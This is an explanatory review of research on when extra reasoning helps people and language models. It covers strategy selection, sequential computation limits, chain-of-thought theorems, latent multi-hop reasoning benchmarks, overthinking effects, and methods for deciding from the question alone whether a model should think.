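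Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict the value of each method from features they can see at a glance. Their model works as follows:

1. A person notices features of a problem, such as the length of a list to be sorted.
2. For each method, the person predicts how good the result will be and how long it will take. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features.
3. The person multiplies the predicted time by its opportunity cost, which is what they could otherwise be earning, and subtracts this from the predicted benefit.
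4. The person usually picks the method with the highest total, but sometimes tries one whose performance is still uncertain, in case it turns out to be better.
5. Afterwards, the person adjusts the weights to fit the result and the time taken.

The third step means that the same problem deserves less thought when a person has something more valuable to do. People estimate the value of their time from how much reward they have been getting per minute. The first three steps involve so little calculation that Lieder and Griffiths think the brain could do them in a fraction of a second. People avoid the regress of reasoning about how to reason by relying on past experience.

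Testing the model required a task in which the best method depends on visible features and an observer can see which method people use. The task was sorting lists of numbers by either of two methods from computer science. Cocktail sort goes back and forth through a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones. In pilot experiments with 200 people, each comparison took about 0.2 seconds in cocktail sort and 1.1 seconds in merge sort. Cocktail sort was therefore faster for short or nearly sorted lists, but it needed so many steps on long lists in nearly reverse order that merge sort was faster for those.

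In the main experiment, 100 people practised both methods on 11 lists. They then saw 18 new lists and chose a method for each, knowing they would have to sort one of the lists by the method they had chosen. Merge sort was best for the six lists that were long and nearly reversed, and people chose it for 4.9 of these on average, or 82 percent.

The number matters because the three main rival models each predicted that people would consistently fail to match the method to the list. In two of them, people learn which method works best on average, and in the third they learn to link methods with types of problem. Lieder and Griffiths simulated all three before running the experiment. Their own model predicted that more than 70 percent of participants would succeed. They report that three further experiments also supported its distinctive predictions.

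Lieder (2020) uses this approach to redefine human rationality as following the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources. This could help resolve a paradox described in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), that people disappoint psychologists with their errors but impress computer scientists with the range of problems they can solve. A method that saves effort on thousands of ordinary problems will produce errors on some, and psychologists often look for the problems where it fails.

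The sorting experiment is good evidence that people can learn when to use a slower method, but only under nearly ideal conditions. They had practised both methods, could feel how long each one took, and could see the features that mattered. A list's length is obvious before anyone sorts it, and its length and order largely determine how many steps each method will need. It is harder to tell in advance how much work most other questions will take.

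## Which tasks need many steps in sequence, and can that be known in advance?

The work a question needs can be measured by its total amount, or by how much of it must happen in order because each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors speed up work that can be done in parallel, but not steps that must happen in order.

### Long work and sequential work

Adding a thousand numbers takes 999 additions. One person has to do them one after another, but 500 people could each add a pair, 250 could then add pairs of those results, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. In general, n numbers take about log₂ n rounds, so a million numbers would take 20. Computer scientists call the number of rounds parallel time, meaning the time a job takes when there are as many processors as it can use.

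Some enormous jobs split up just as well. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), imagines looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But each group can be checked independently, so hardly any of the work is sequential, and with one processor per group the search would take little longer than a single check.

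Repeated squaring seems to be the opposite. Each step squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by N, and the next step does the same to that remainder. Starting from 2 with N = 77, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each squaring needs the previous remainder, so a second processor can help with the multiplication inside a step but can't start the next step early. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed using this to lock a message for a chosen length of time. Rivest set a public puzzle in 1999 with about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of squaring on an ordinary processor.

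A person who knows the factors of N can skip the sequence. Since 77 = 7 × 11, the remainders of the powers of 2 when divided by 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. The puzzle is therefore sequential only if large numbers are hard to factor and nobody finds another shortcut.

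Nobody has proved either, and confidence in the first has fallen. In December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The details are secret. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA is affected, according to a roundup by Tsai (2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). RSA is an encryption method that would fail if factoring were easy.

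### What is proved and what is conjecture

A problem is in the class P if an ordinary computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Within P is the class NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes this as time polynomial in log n, where n is the input's size, given polynomially many processors. Adding numbers is in NC.

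Aaronson's harder example is to pair n men with n women so that everyone gets a willing partner, given a list of who would date whom. Researchers found fast parallel methods in the 1980s, but these relied on random choices and could occasionally fail. It took until June 2026 for five researchers to find one that doesn't use randomness. So the lack of a known parallel shortcut is weak evidence that none exists.

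Better evidence comes from P-complete problems, the hardest problems in P to split up. The standard example is computing the output of a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed inputs. Any problem in P can be quickly rewritten as such a network, so a fast parallel method for evaluating networks would put all of P into NC. Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that no such method exists. If they are right, NC is smaller than P and P-complete problems need long sequences of steps.

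AI systems settled many old questions about computation in 2026, but this does not seem to be one of them. The closest result is VP ≠ VNP, a theorem about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the theorem gives no technique for separating traditional classes such as P and NC. It does not even imply that shallow networks of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot count the solutions to problems like the search for 300 friends, though that counting looks far harder than anything in P.

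Fortnow also mentions an older theorem showing that some long calculations don't need many steps in sequence. If a calculation uses only additions and multiplications, and the formula it computes has a moderate degree (the highest power in it), the calculation can always be rearranged into about (log n)² successive levels. The theorem doesn't apply to repeated squaring because the degree doubles at every step, reaching 1,024 after ten squarings.

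### Why one forward pass runs out of steps

A language model does a lot of work in parallel in each forward pass, but the pass goes through a fixed number of layers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) worked out how many steps that allows when each step depends on the one before. They break the network into operations on at most two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and find the longest path from input to output. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add two pairs and one to add their sums.

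In the largest model of Google's Gemma 3 family, the longest chain of dependent steps in one pass has 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, and the total is at most 11,662 at the maximum input length. A question ten times longer may need ten times as many dependent steps, but the pass that answers it has only slightly more.

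Writing a token gets around the limit because it is the only way a result from the last layer can return to the first. For example, suppose a model is given the table A→D, B→A, C→F, D→C, E→B, F→E and asked where four links from A lead. If it writes its steps, it produces D, C, F and E, and has to look up only one row per pass. If it must answer immediately, it has to find D in its early layers, use D to find C in later ones, and then find F and E in the layers that are left. If it finds D too late, too few layers remain for the rest.

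The model could use fewer rounds by first working out, in one round, where two links lead from every letter (A→C, B→D, C→E, D→F, E→A, F→B). Applying that new table twice gives A→C→E, the same answer. If the model kept doubling the number of links each row covers, a thousand links would take about ten rounds, so the task needs fewer sequential steps than it seems to. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, while the number of layers is fixed. The method also requires each row to use the others, and in a standard language model a token can draw only on text that comes before it, so the first row can't look up the second.

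### The theorems on chain of thought

Theorists have used this idea to prove results about the transformer, the standard design for language models. The results concern inputs that grow without limit, and each depends on assumptions.

Guhao Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly output the answers to arithmetic expressions or systems of linear equations of every length, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. A transformer of constant size can solve both by writing out the derivation. The proof that direct answers fail assumes that the numbers inside the network have a number of digits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It also assumes a conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Under this conjecture, networks of gates with a fixed number of levels can't do everything that ordinary gates can do with about log n levels,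 where n is the input's length, even if some gates in the fixed-level networks can take majority votes over any number of inputs.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, also in 2023, studied how the number of written steps affects what a model can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can recognise any pattern that a device with a fixed number of internal states could recognise by reading the text once. With polynomially many steps, it can solve every problem in P. These results apply to a slight generalisation of the standard design, and the gain from a proportional number of steps again depends on a conjecture.

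In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can't tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They assume that the numbers inside the transformer have a fixed number of digits, however long the input is. With T written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. It writes the output of one gate at a time and looks back at earlier tokens for that gate's inputs. It would solve the standard P-complete problem the same way.

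The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and they don't give the length at which a particular model fails. Counting 1s takes only about log n rounds, as adding does, so it is not very sequential. A model with a fixed number of layers fails on long enough inputs even when a task can be done mostly in parallel, so a failure to answer immediately doesn't show that a task is sequential.

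### How much models can do without writing

Measurements can show where actual models fail. A common test asks a question that requires recalling one fact to find another, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing anything in between.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a controlled experiment that trained models further on invented facts, so that they couldn't have already seen the combined answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Both kinds of question need two steps, so the number of layers can't explain the difference, and how the model learned the facts also matters.

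Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested newer models on questions about real facts, chosen so that guessing a common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7 percent of the two-step questions and 3.9 percent of the three-step questions right. The table gives the results for two models from 2025, with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question).

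| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model did little or no better than chance. Stronger models have since come out, so the table shows where the limit was at the end of 2025. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, which may have lowered the scores, but some reasoning may have gone undetected, which would have raised them.

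Filler tokens contain no intermediate results. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count, adding 300 of them hardly lengthens the longest path through the network, but it gives the model many more places to compute in parallel. The gain from filler therefore suggests that the models were limited by something besides depth. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that filler also improved immediate answers to maths problems, as did repeating the problem several times.

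To compare dependent steps with parallel ones, Greenblatt asked models to add up several separate facts, such as the ages at which different people died. Models can recall these facts at the same time, and they did better on these sums than on chains of the same number of facts, though by less than Greenblatt had expected.

One more dependent step can still greatly reduce accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent of questions right when the answer was the sum of two numerical facts, but only 7.3 percent when the answer was the element whose atomic number was that sum. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89 to 36 percent.

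Models are much better at following links when the facts are in the prompt than when they have to recall them. When Greenblatt put the relevant tables in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 followed two or three links perfectly and four links more than 75 percent of the time. Repeating a table may help because the rows in the second copy can draw on all of the first. The comparison suggests that recalling a fact from the weights uses more of the network than finding it in the text.

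The figure of 11,662 steps is an upper limit for a different model, counted in single additions and multiplications. These results suggest that a trained model may use few of them for the steps a question needs. Counting layers can show that a task is beyond a model, but it is a poor guide to which tasks the model will manage.

Models may also need their written steps when they have plenty of them. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined the numbers inside models while they wrote a chain of thought. On fairly simple tasks, those numbers could predict the final answer early on. On tasks that combine several parts, they were almost useless for predicting it until the last one or two steps, as one would expect if the model were computing the answer as it wrote rather than writing out one it had already found.

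### Models that reuse their layers

Engineers can also add steps without adding text. A looped model sends its lists of numbers through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Using ten layers six times gives sixty layers of computation in sequence, but the model stores the weights of only ten. A fixed number of loops still limits how many dependent steps the model can take, though the limit is higher. Letting the number vary from question to question removes that limit, as a chain of thought does.

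Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how the longest path grows in two related designs. A recurrent model passes a running summary from each token to the next, so the path can lengthen with every token. Another design feeds the network's final list of numbers back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas are:

- standard transformer: L × (log T + log D)
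- recurrent model: (L + T) × log D
- numbers fed back in: L × C × (log T + log D)

L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values representing each token, and C the number of times the output goes back in as input. With L = 50, T = 10,000, D = 4,096 and C = 1,000, the results are about 1,300, 120,000 and 1.3 million.

The researchers' main concern is that people can read a chain of thought but not these hidden steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) develops a related measure for the same reason, and likewise takes the hidden depth of a standard transformer to be proportional to its number of layers. Hidden steps have less effect on the question of when to think longer, because each loop takes time and electricity and someone still has to decide how many to run for each question.

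### Can the number of steps be known in advance?

No program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This result, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, limits any forecast of how many steps a task needs.

If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to build another program, D. Given the text of any program, D runs H to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. If H's answer is "it stops", D runs forever, and if the answer is "it runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong, and no such program can exist.

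We can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. But the same argument as before shows that no method can always find out much faster. Suppose a method H always answered within half a million steps. We build D as before, so that it runs forever if H answers "yes" and stops if H answers "no". When D is given its own text, it never stops if H answers "yes", and if H answers "no", it stops after little more than half a million steps, which is within the deadline. H is wrong either way, so any correct method must need roughly the full million steps on some inputs. This proof doesn't rely on any conjecture, although "roughly" covers some overhead from one program running another.

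The limit applies to language models because a user can ask one what any program does. So no quick inspection of a question can always reveal how long the chain of thought has to be. But the proof uses an input designed to make the prediction fail, and most questions are not designed that way.

Sometimes the number of steps is obvious even though the answer isn't. A request to square a number 1,000 times modulo N specifies the number of steps, and a person multiplying 17 by 24 knows roughly how many steps the school method takes. For other tasks, similar questions need very different amounts of work. One such task starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, from 27 takes 111, and from 28 takes 18. The difference isn't apparent from looking at the numbers. The average number of steps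 is much more regular and rises at a steady rate as the starting numbers get larger.

### Predicting typical cases

Forecasts that are usually right can be useful even if no method can be right every time. The best-studied example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. It is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that even if no method solves SAT quickly in every case, existing programs may work well on the formulas people care about.

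Frank Hutter and colleagues reported in 2014 that they could predict how long such programs would take. They trained statistical models on recorded run times, using information from short trial runs and features of each formula that are quick to compute, such as its numbers of variables and clauses and which variables appear together. They then tested the models on formulas the models had not seen. The study covered 11 programs and 35 collections of problems, including random and industrial SAT formulas, route planning and other optimisation problems. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, performed best overall.

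The success of these models is good evidence that forecasting can work despite the halting result. But the models learned from many earlier runs on similar problems, and they may not work on a new kind. Computing the features also took time, which is wasted on a formula that a solver would finish instantly.

Moreover, they predicted how long a particular program would take, not how much work the problem requires. The work required is much harder to know, because it depends on every possible method, including those nobody has found. From 1999 many researchers assumed that any method for 3-SAT, a standard form of SAT, must take time 2^(cn) on some formulas, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed positive number. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method that disproved this assumption. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the method.

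Deciding whether to think longer usually requires only the easier forecast, which is how many steps the methods a person or model already has would take. The value of a computation also depends on whether those steps would improve the answer, which their number doesn't show. Hutter and colleagues' solvers came with many recorded runs and with features that experts had designed over years. A system that answers questions on any subject has no such features, unless the model's internal state contains signs of how difficult a question is.

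## Does more thinking always give a language model a better answer?

A longer chain of thought lets a language model work through more steps in sequence, but it doesn't guarantee a better answer. More thinking helps a great deal in mathematics and, in newer models, on many other tasks. Sometimes it uses more computation without improving the answer, and sometimes it lowers accuracy.

### How far the human distinction fits

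Engineers often call a direct answer System 1 and a chain of thought System 2. Early support for this comparison with human thinking came from puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave such puzzles to a series of OpenAI models, along with trick questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). As the models grew, they increasingly gave the tempting wrong answers that people give, until ChatGPT, which mostly answered correctly.

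The preprint of this work, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), reports results on 200 new versions of the problems, which assistants wrote so that the models could not have memorised the answers. On the 150 modelled on Frederick's test, a late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 86.7 percent of the time. For example, when told that a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together and that the food processor costs $40 more, it priced the rice cooker at $160 instead of $80. Across all 200 problems, GPT-3 got 10.5 percent right, compared with 79.5 percent for ChatGPT and 97 percent for GPT-4.

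Two results suggest that GPT-3's mistakes are not failures to stop and think, although they look like it. Telling GPT-3 to think step by step raised its accuracy on the 150 reflection problems only from 5.3 to 18 percent. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, but they stayed accurate when Hagendorff and colleagues prevented them from doing so. These newer models had become better at answering directly, so a direct answer does not have to contain the errors that Kahneman attributes to System 1.

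When models go wrong, they also don't reliably make the mistakes people make. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most of the wrong answers older models gave on tests of bias were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 showed human biases most often, in 21.7 percent of its responses. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly beat a human control group on Wason's card problem. But they made a familiar human error when judging how common words are, a judgment people tend to base on how easily examples come to mind. The size of the error depended on the language of the question.

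A more direct test is whether turning on a model's reasoning affects it the way dual-process theory predicts deliberation affects people. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had six models shop in a simulated online grocery, with reasoning either off or set to high. One nudge was a preselected product, which is supposed to influence people automatically. Another was a message that other shoppers preferred a product, which is supposed to work by giving people something to consider. Deliberation should therefore weaken the effect of preselection and strengthen the effect of the message.

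Across 3,600 simulated shoppers, switching from no reasoning to high reasoning cut the share who chose the preselected product from 92 to 86 percent but raised the share who chose the recommended product from 96 to 98 percent. Reasoning made no difference when the shop did not promote any product. The effect varied widely, and in Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning cut the share who kept the preselected product from 84 percent to 48 percent, which is about the rate expected by chance.

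Halimeh and colleagues describe the parallel as functional, meaning it concerns how the models behave, not how they work inside. They also note that people switch between modes as the situation demands, whereas a model's training and settings largely determine how much it reasons.

The comparison with human fast and slow thinking is weaker inside the model. When a single model offers both modes, the same weights produce both the direct answer and the reasoned one. The slow mode is just many runs of the fast one, whereas Evans and Stanovich think deliberation in people is a different type of processing. Even *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which applies the term "System 1" to many kinds of fast decision models, warns against treating the two systems as sharply separate modules.

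### Where thinking helps

*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* found that ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 preferred deliberation about as strongly as people do. This doesn't settle whether thinking longer improves a model's answers, because the models probably learned the preference from text that people wrote. To find out, researchers need to give a model the same questions with different amounts of thinking and compare its answers.

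In 2024 Zayne Sprague and colleagues combined results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Writing out a chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On an exam covering many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

The models in that study were mostly ordinary ones that had been asked to write out their steps. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason, and the gains now extend well beyond equations. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) compared two small OLMo 3 models, one trained to write a chain of thought and one not. Both answered questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions, such as how many years passed between two events. On questions that required reasoning, the model that wrote a chain scored 15 points higher. It still scored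 12.6 points higher when the researchers replaced the people, places and numbers in the articles with invented ones. The two models had different training, so the chain itself may not account for the whole gain.

Researchers can avoid that problem by changing only a model's effort level. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated physics experiments. A model sees seven pictures from inside an apparatus and has to work out what someone did to it from outside. For example, it may have to tell from a pendulum and a helium balloon in a closed vehicle whether the driver braked or turned. The model has to identify six events in a row, and its answer counts only if all six are right. Tighidet and colleagues varied the effort level of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on their Wikipedia questions.

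| Model and test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, physics experiments | 59.5% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, physics experiments | 15.5% | 21.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, real articles | 90.8% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, articles with invented details | 87.7% | 89.9% | 88.3% |

GPT-6.1 Sol improved with each increase in effort on a physics test that requires reading pictures and keeping track of a physical system, unlike school algebra problems. The other model in that test did best at medium effort, as did GPT-OSS-20B.

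More thinking can also help a model work in a team. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) put models into small teams in which a scripted teammate caused a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withdrawing after becoming upset. They counted only tasks that a model could solve by itself. High effort raised the overall scores of five of the six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points, but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Averaged over all six, the gain was 8.4 points on noticing and doing things nobody had asked for, and 6.9 on responding to an upset colleague.

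Sprague's finding needs updating. Thinking still helps most clearly in mathematics and logic, but a lot of thinking can also improve answers on tasks without equations if the model uses it well. The gains outside mathematics vary more from model to model, so the type of task is only a rough guide to whether to think longer.

### Wasted computation and lost accuracy

Overthinking can mean that extra computation is wasted or that it makes the answer worse. Much of the research from 2025 was about waste. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Xingyu Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote long chains of thought for trivial sums. The models still got the answer, but they spent extra time and money producing more solutions when the first was usually right.

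Models can also underthink in long chains of thought. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), Yue Wang and colleagues found that models working on hard mathematics often abandoned a promising approach before finishing it and started another. Discouraging this switching raised their accuracy. A chain can therefore contain thousands of tokens without the sequence of steps the problem needs, so its length is a poor measure of useful thinking.

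Extra thinking usually helps, but each improvement takes more computation than the last. GPT-6.1 Sol used an average of 472 reasoning tokens per physics question at low effort, 1,218 at medium and 3,287 at high. Each additional right answer took about 10,000 extra tokens when moving from low to medium effort, and about 30,000 when moving from medium to high. In the teamwork tests, high effort raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 71.0 to 76.8 but multiplied the cost of running it by 4.8.

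Lost accuracy is a more serious problem, because then thinking would not be worthwhile even if it cost nothing.

### Is the decline real?

A model can give different answers to the same question, so its score changes a little from run to run. GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort scored 68 percent in Lin and colleagues' main comparison, instead of the 67 percent in the table. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) report bigger differences in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, a study of how well models track what people believe. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.694 in one comparison and 0.665 in another, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.586 and 0.525. Changes in the set-up may explain part of this, but a three-point fall between two effort levels needs checking.

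Two scores of around 67 percent, each based on 200 questions, can easily differ by nine points by chance. Sol's gain of 14.5 points is too large for that. At Gemini's lower scores, the margin is about seven points, so its fall of 13.5 points from medium to high effort was not just chance either. Results for single experiments are much less certain. Sol's accuracy on one optical apparatus fell from 70 to 50 percent, a difference of two answers out of ten.

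The decline in GPT-OSS-20B was only 1.6 points, but the evidence for it is stronger. Tighidet and colleagues compared the same questions at both effort levels, 1,200 on real articles and 12,000 on altered ones, and the decline was statistically reliable in both sets. The model still did better at high effort than at low.

Wu and colleagues counted the tasks on which each model scored better or worse at high effort. If effort made no difference, a changed score would be equally likely to rise or fall. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse on 36 tasks and better on 18, and a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 2.7 points overall, but it did better on 40 tasks and worse on 29, so its improvement could easily be chance.

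Some declines are real but come mostly from token limits rather than the quality of the thinking. Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning may never give a proper answer. In the physics test, Gemini had a limit of 6,144 tokens and averaged 5,870 at high effort, so most of its chains must have come close to the limit. Sol averaged 3,330 tokens with a limit of 8,192. If a response contained no usable answer, the researchers allowed one short follow-up at low effort. Lin and colleagues conclude that models differ in how well they use extra deliberation, but the token limit could explain much of Gemini's decline.

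The same problem affects the best-known evidence that thinking hurts social reasoning. Gong and colleagues used HiToM, a set of stories in which characters move objects and deceive one another. The hardest questions involve beliefs nested four deep, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora believes. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort level and 0.693 at its highest. Changing the effort level made little difference on two easier sets of social questions.

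DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long. The researchers had set a limit of 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English, so many of these answers may have been cut off. In another experiment, they stopped a small model, Qwen3-8B, after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer. Its score rose from 0.481 to 0.706, above the 0.558 it got without reasoning. This could mean that further thinking was making its answers worse, or only that it now always gave an answer.

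*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, found that reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on very easy puzzles, did better on moderately hard ones and failed completely on the hardest. Critics replied that some of the hardest puzzles had no solution and that others needed more text than the models could write. For example, moving a tower of 15 disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 32,767 moves, and the models had to list them all.

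For someone using a model with a fixed length limit, a cut-off answer is as useless as a wrong one. A higher limit may help if the model ran out of room, but if its reasoning went wrong, a higher limit would only let it reason badly for longer.

### How thinking can make an answer worse

A model that reasons for longer may find the right answer and then abandon it, which is one of several ways researchers think longer reasoning can do harm. Gong and colleagues think this is common in social reasoning because intermediate steps are hard to check. A model can check an algebra result by substituting it back into the equation, but it has no equally firm test of what a character intended. Each time it reconsiders such a question, it risks changing a right answer and has little chance of recognising a wrong one.

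One tested remedy stops a model's reasoning once it has written "wait" too many times, since reasoning models often write the word before reconsidering. This raised one model's score on HiToM from 0.571 to 0.701, but changed almost nothing on the easiest of the three tests. Being able to reconsider an answer also doesn't guarantee being able to correct it. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures in reflection when eight leading models were asked to invent new puzzles for Frederick's test, find the faults in them, devise strategies for doing better and try again.

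Longer reasoning also gives irrelevant details more chances to influence the answer. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues tested this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). One question asked how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but also mentioned the probability that the apple was of a particular variety. Claude models of the time became more distracted by such details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but tended to apply the solution of a famous problem to a question that only resembled it.

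Answer options can distract a model in a similar way. When Gong and colleagues removed them from HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691. With the options present, the model had looked for reasons to pick one of them instead of following the story. Qwen3-8B did worse without the options when it answered directly, which suggests that they can help a model that answers quickly, even though they can mislead one that reasons at length.

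A chain of thought can also build on a misreading. In one physics question, Gemini described two electrical probes as stationary when both had moved, then attributed the change to the wrong source. Lin and colleagues suggest that higher effort may lead a model to look at more details of a picture without interpreting them better, and that later steps then build on its mistakes. They sorted 100 wrong answers from three models by main cause and found that 38 began with a failure to see what was in the pictures. More reasoning can't do much to fix these errors unless the model looks at the pictures again.

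Kimi K3.1 Pro had the opposite trouble and looked at too little. Some of the teamwork tasks required the model to notice a problem that nobody had assigned to anyone, and Kimi's pass rate on these fell from 52 to 27 percent at high effort. It wrote 26 percent more tokens per run but opened files and used other tools 54 times instead of 89. It concentrated on its own assignment and never came across the problem, so a model that acts in the world can end up thinking more instead of finding things out.

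Some of the apparent harm from more thinking depends on what counts as a good answer. All six models in the teamwork study scored lower at high effort when a pushy teammate demanded a worse deal for the team, because they gave in more often. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in 96 percent of the time at high effort and 90 percent at the default setting. But the scoring rewarded firmness. At the default setting, models that gave in still reached agreements worth 93 percent of the best possible total, about the same as models that held firm but didn't get the best deal. Similarly, a shopper in the grocery experiment who buys what others recommend has not necessarily made a mistake.

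Finally, putting a task into words may interfere with it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on six tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. A chain of thought also made models worse at three of them: recognising faces, learning categories that have exceptions, and judging whether strings of letters follow an unstated grammar. On the grammar task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored up to 36 points below GPT-4o, which answered directly. On the other three tasks, a chain of thought did not hurt the models' performance and sometimes improved it. Research on when people think too much can therefore suggest where models might have the same problem, but each case has to be tested separately.

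## Can a model tell from the question alone that it needs to think?

The type of task is only a rough guide to whether thinking will help, so a system does better to judge each question separately. In mode selection, the system makes this judgment when it is hardest, with only the question to go on.

To estimate from the question alone whether a model needs to think longer, a system can ask the model, examine the numbers inside the network after the model has read it, or measure features of the question such as its length and vocabulary.

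### Early exit with nothing to inspect

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) treats mode selection as an extreme case of early exit. An early-exit monitor checks a chain of thought after each step, whereas mode selection runs the same monitor once, before the first step. The researchers insert a "fake thought" where the reasoning would go. This is either an empty block or a stock sentence such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking". If the monitor accepts it, the model answers straight away.

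The study compares nine methods. Two are fixed rules, always thinking and never thinking. Four others put a question to a model in words:

- FlashThink asks a second model whether the reasoning so far is enough.
- PromptConf asks the model to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".
- Dynasor-CoT prompts the model for its current answer and checks whether repeated answers agree.
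- Pre-Judge asks the model whether the question needs reasoning.

The remaining three use the network's internal numbers. ProbeConf runs a small classifier on the last layer. DEER has the model write a trial answer and measures how much probability the model gave to those tokens. Entropy also uses a trial answer, but measures how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives. DEER and Entropy therefore rely on a trial answer as well as the question.

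Tan and colleagues ran all nine on three Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model. The four tests were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), AIME 2025 (30 harder competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The table gives the 7-billion model's results on GPQA.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Random choice using as many tokens |
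|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 47.5% | 8,447 | – |
| Never think | 19.2% | 688 | – |
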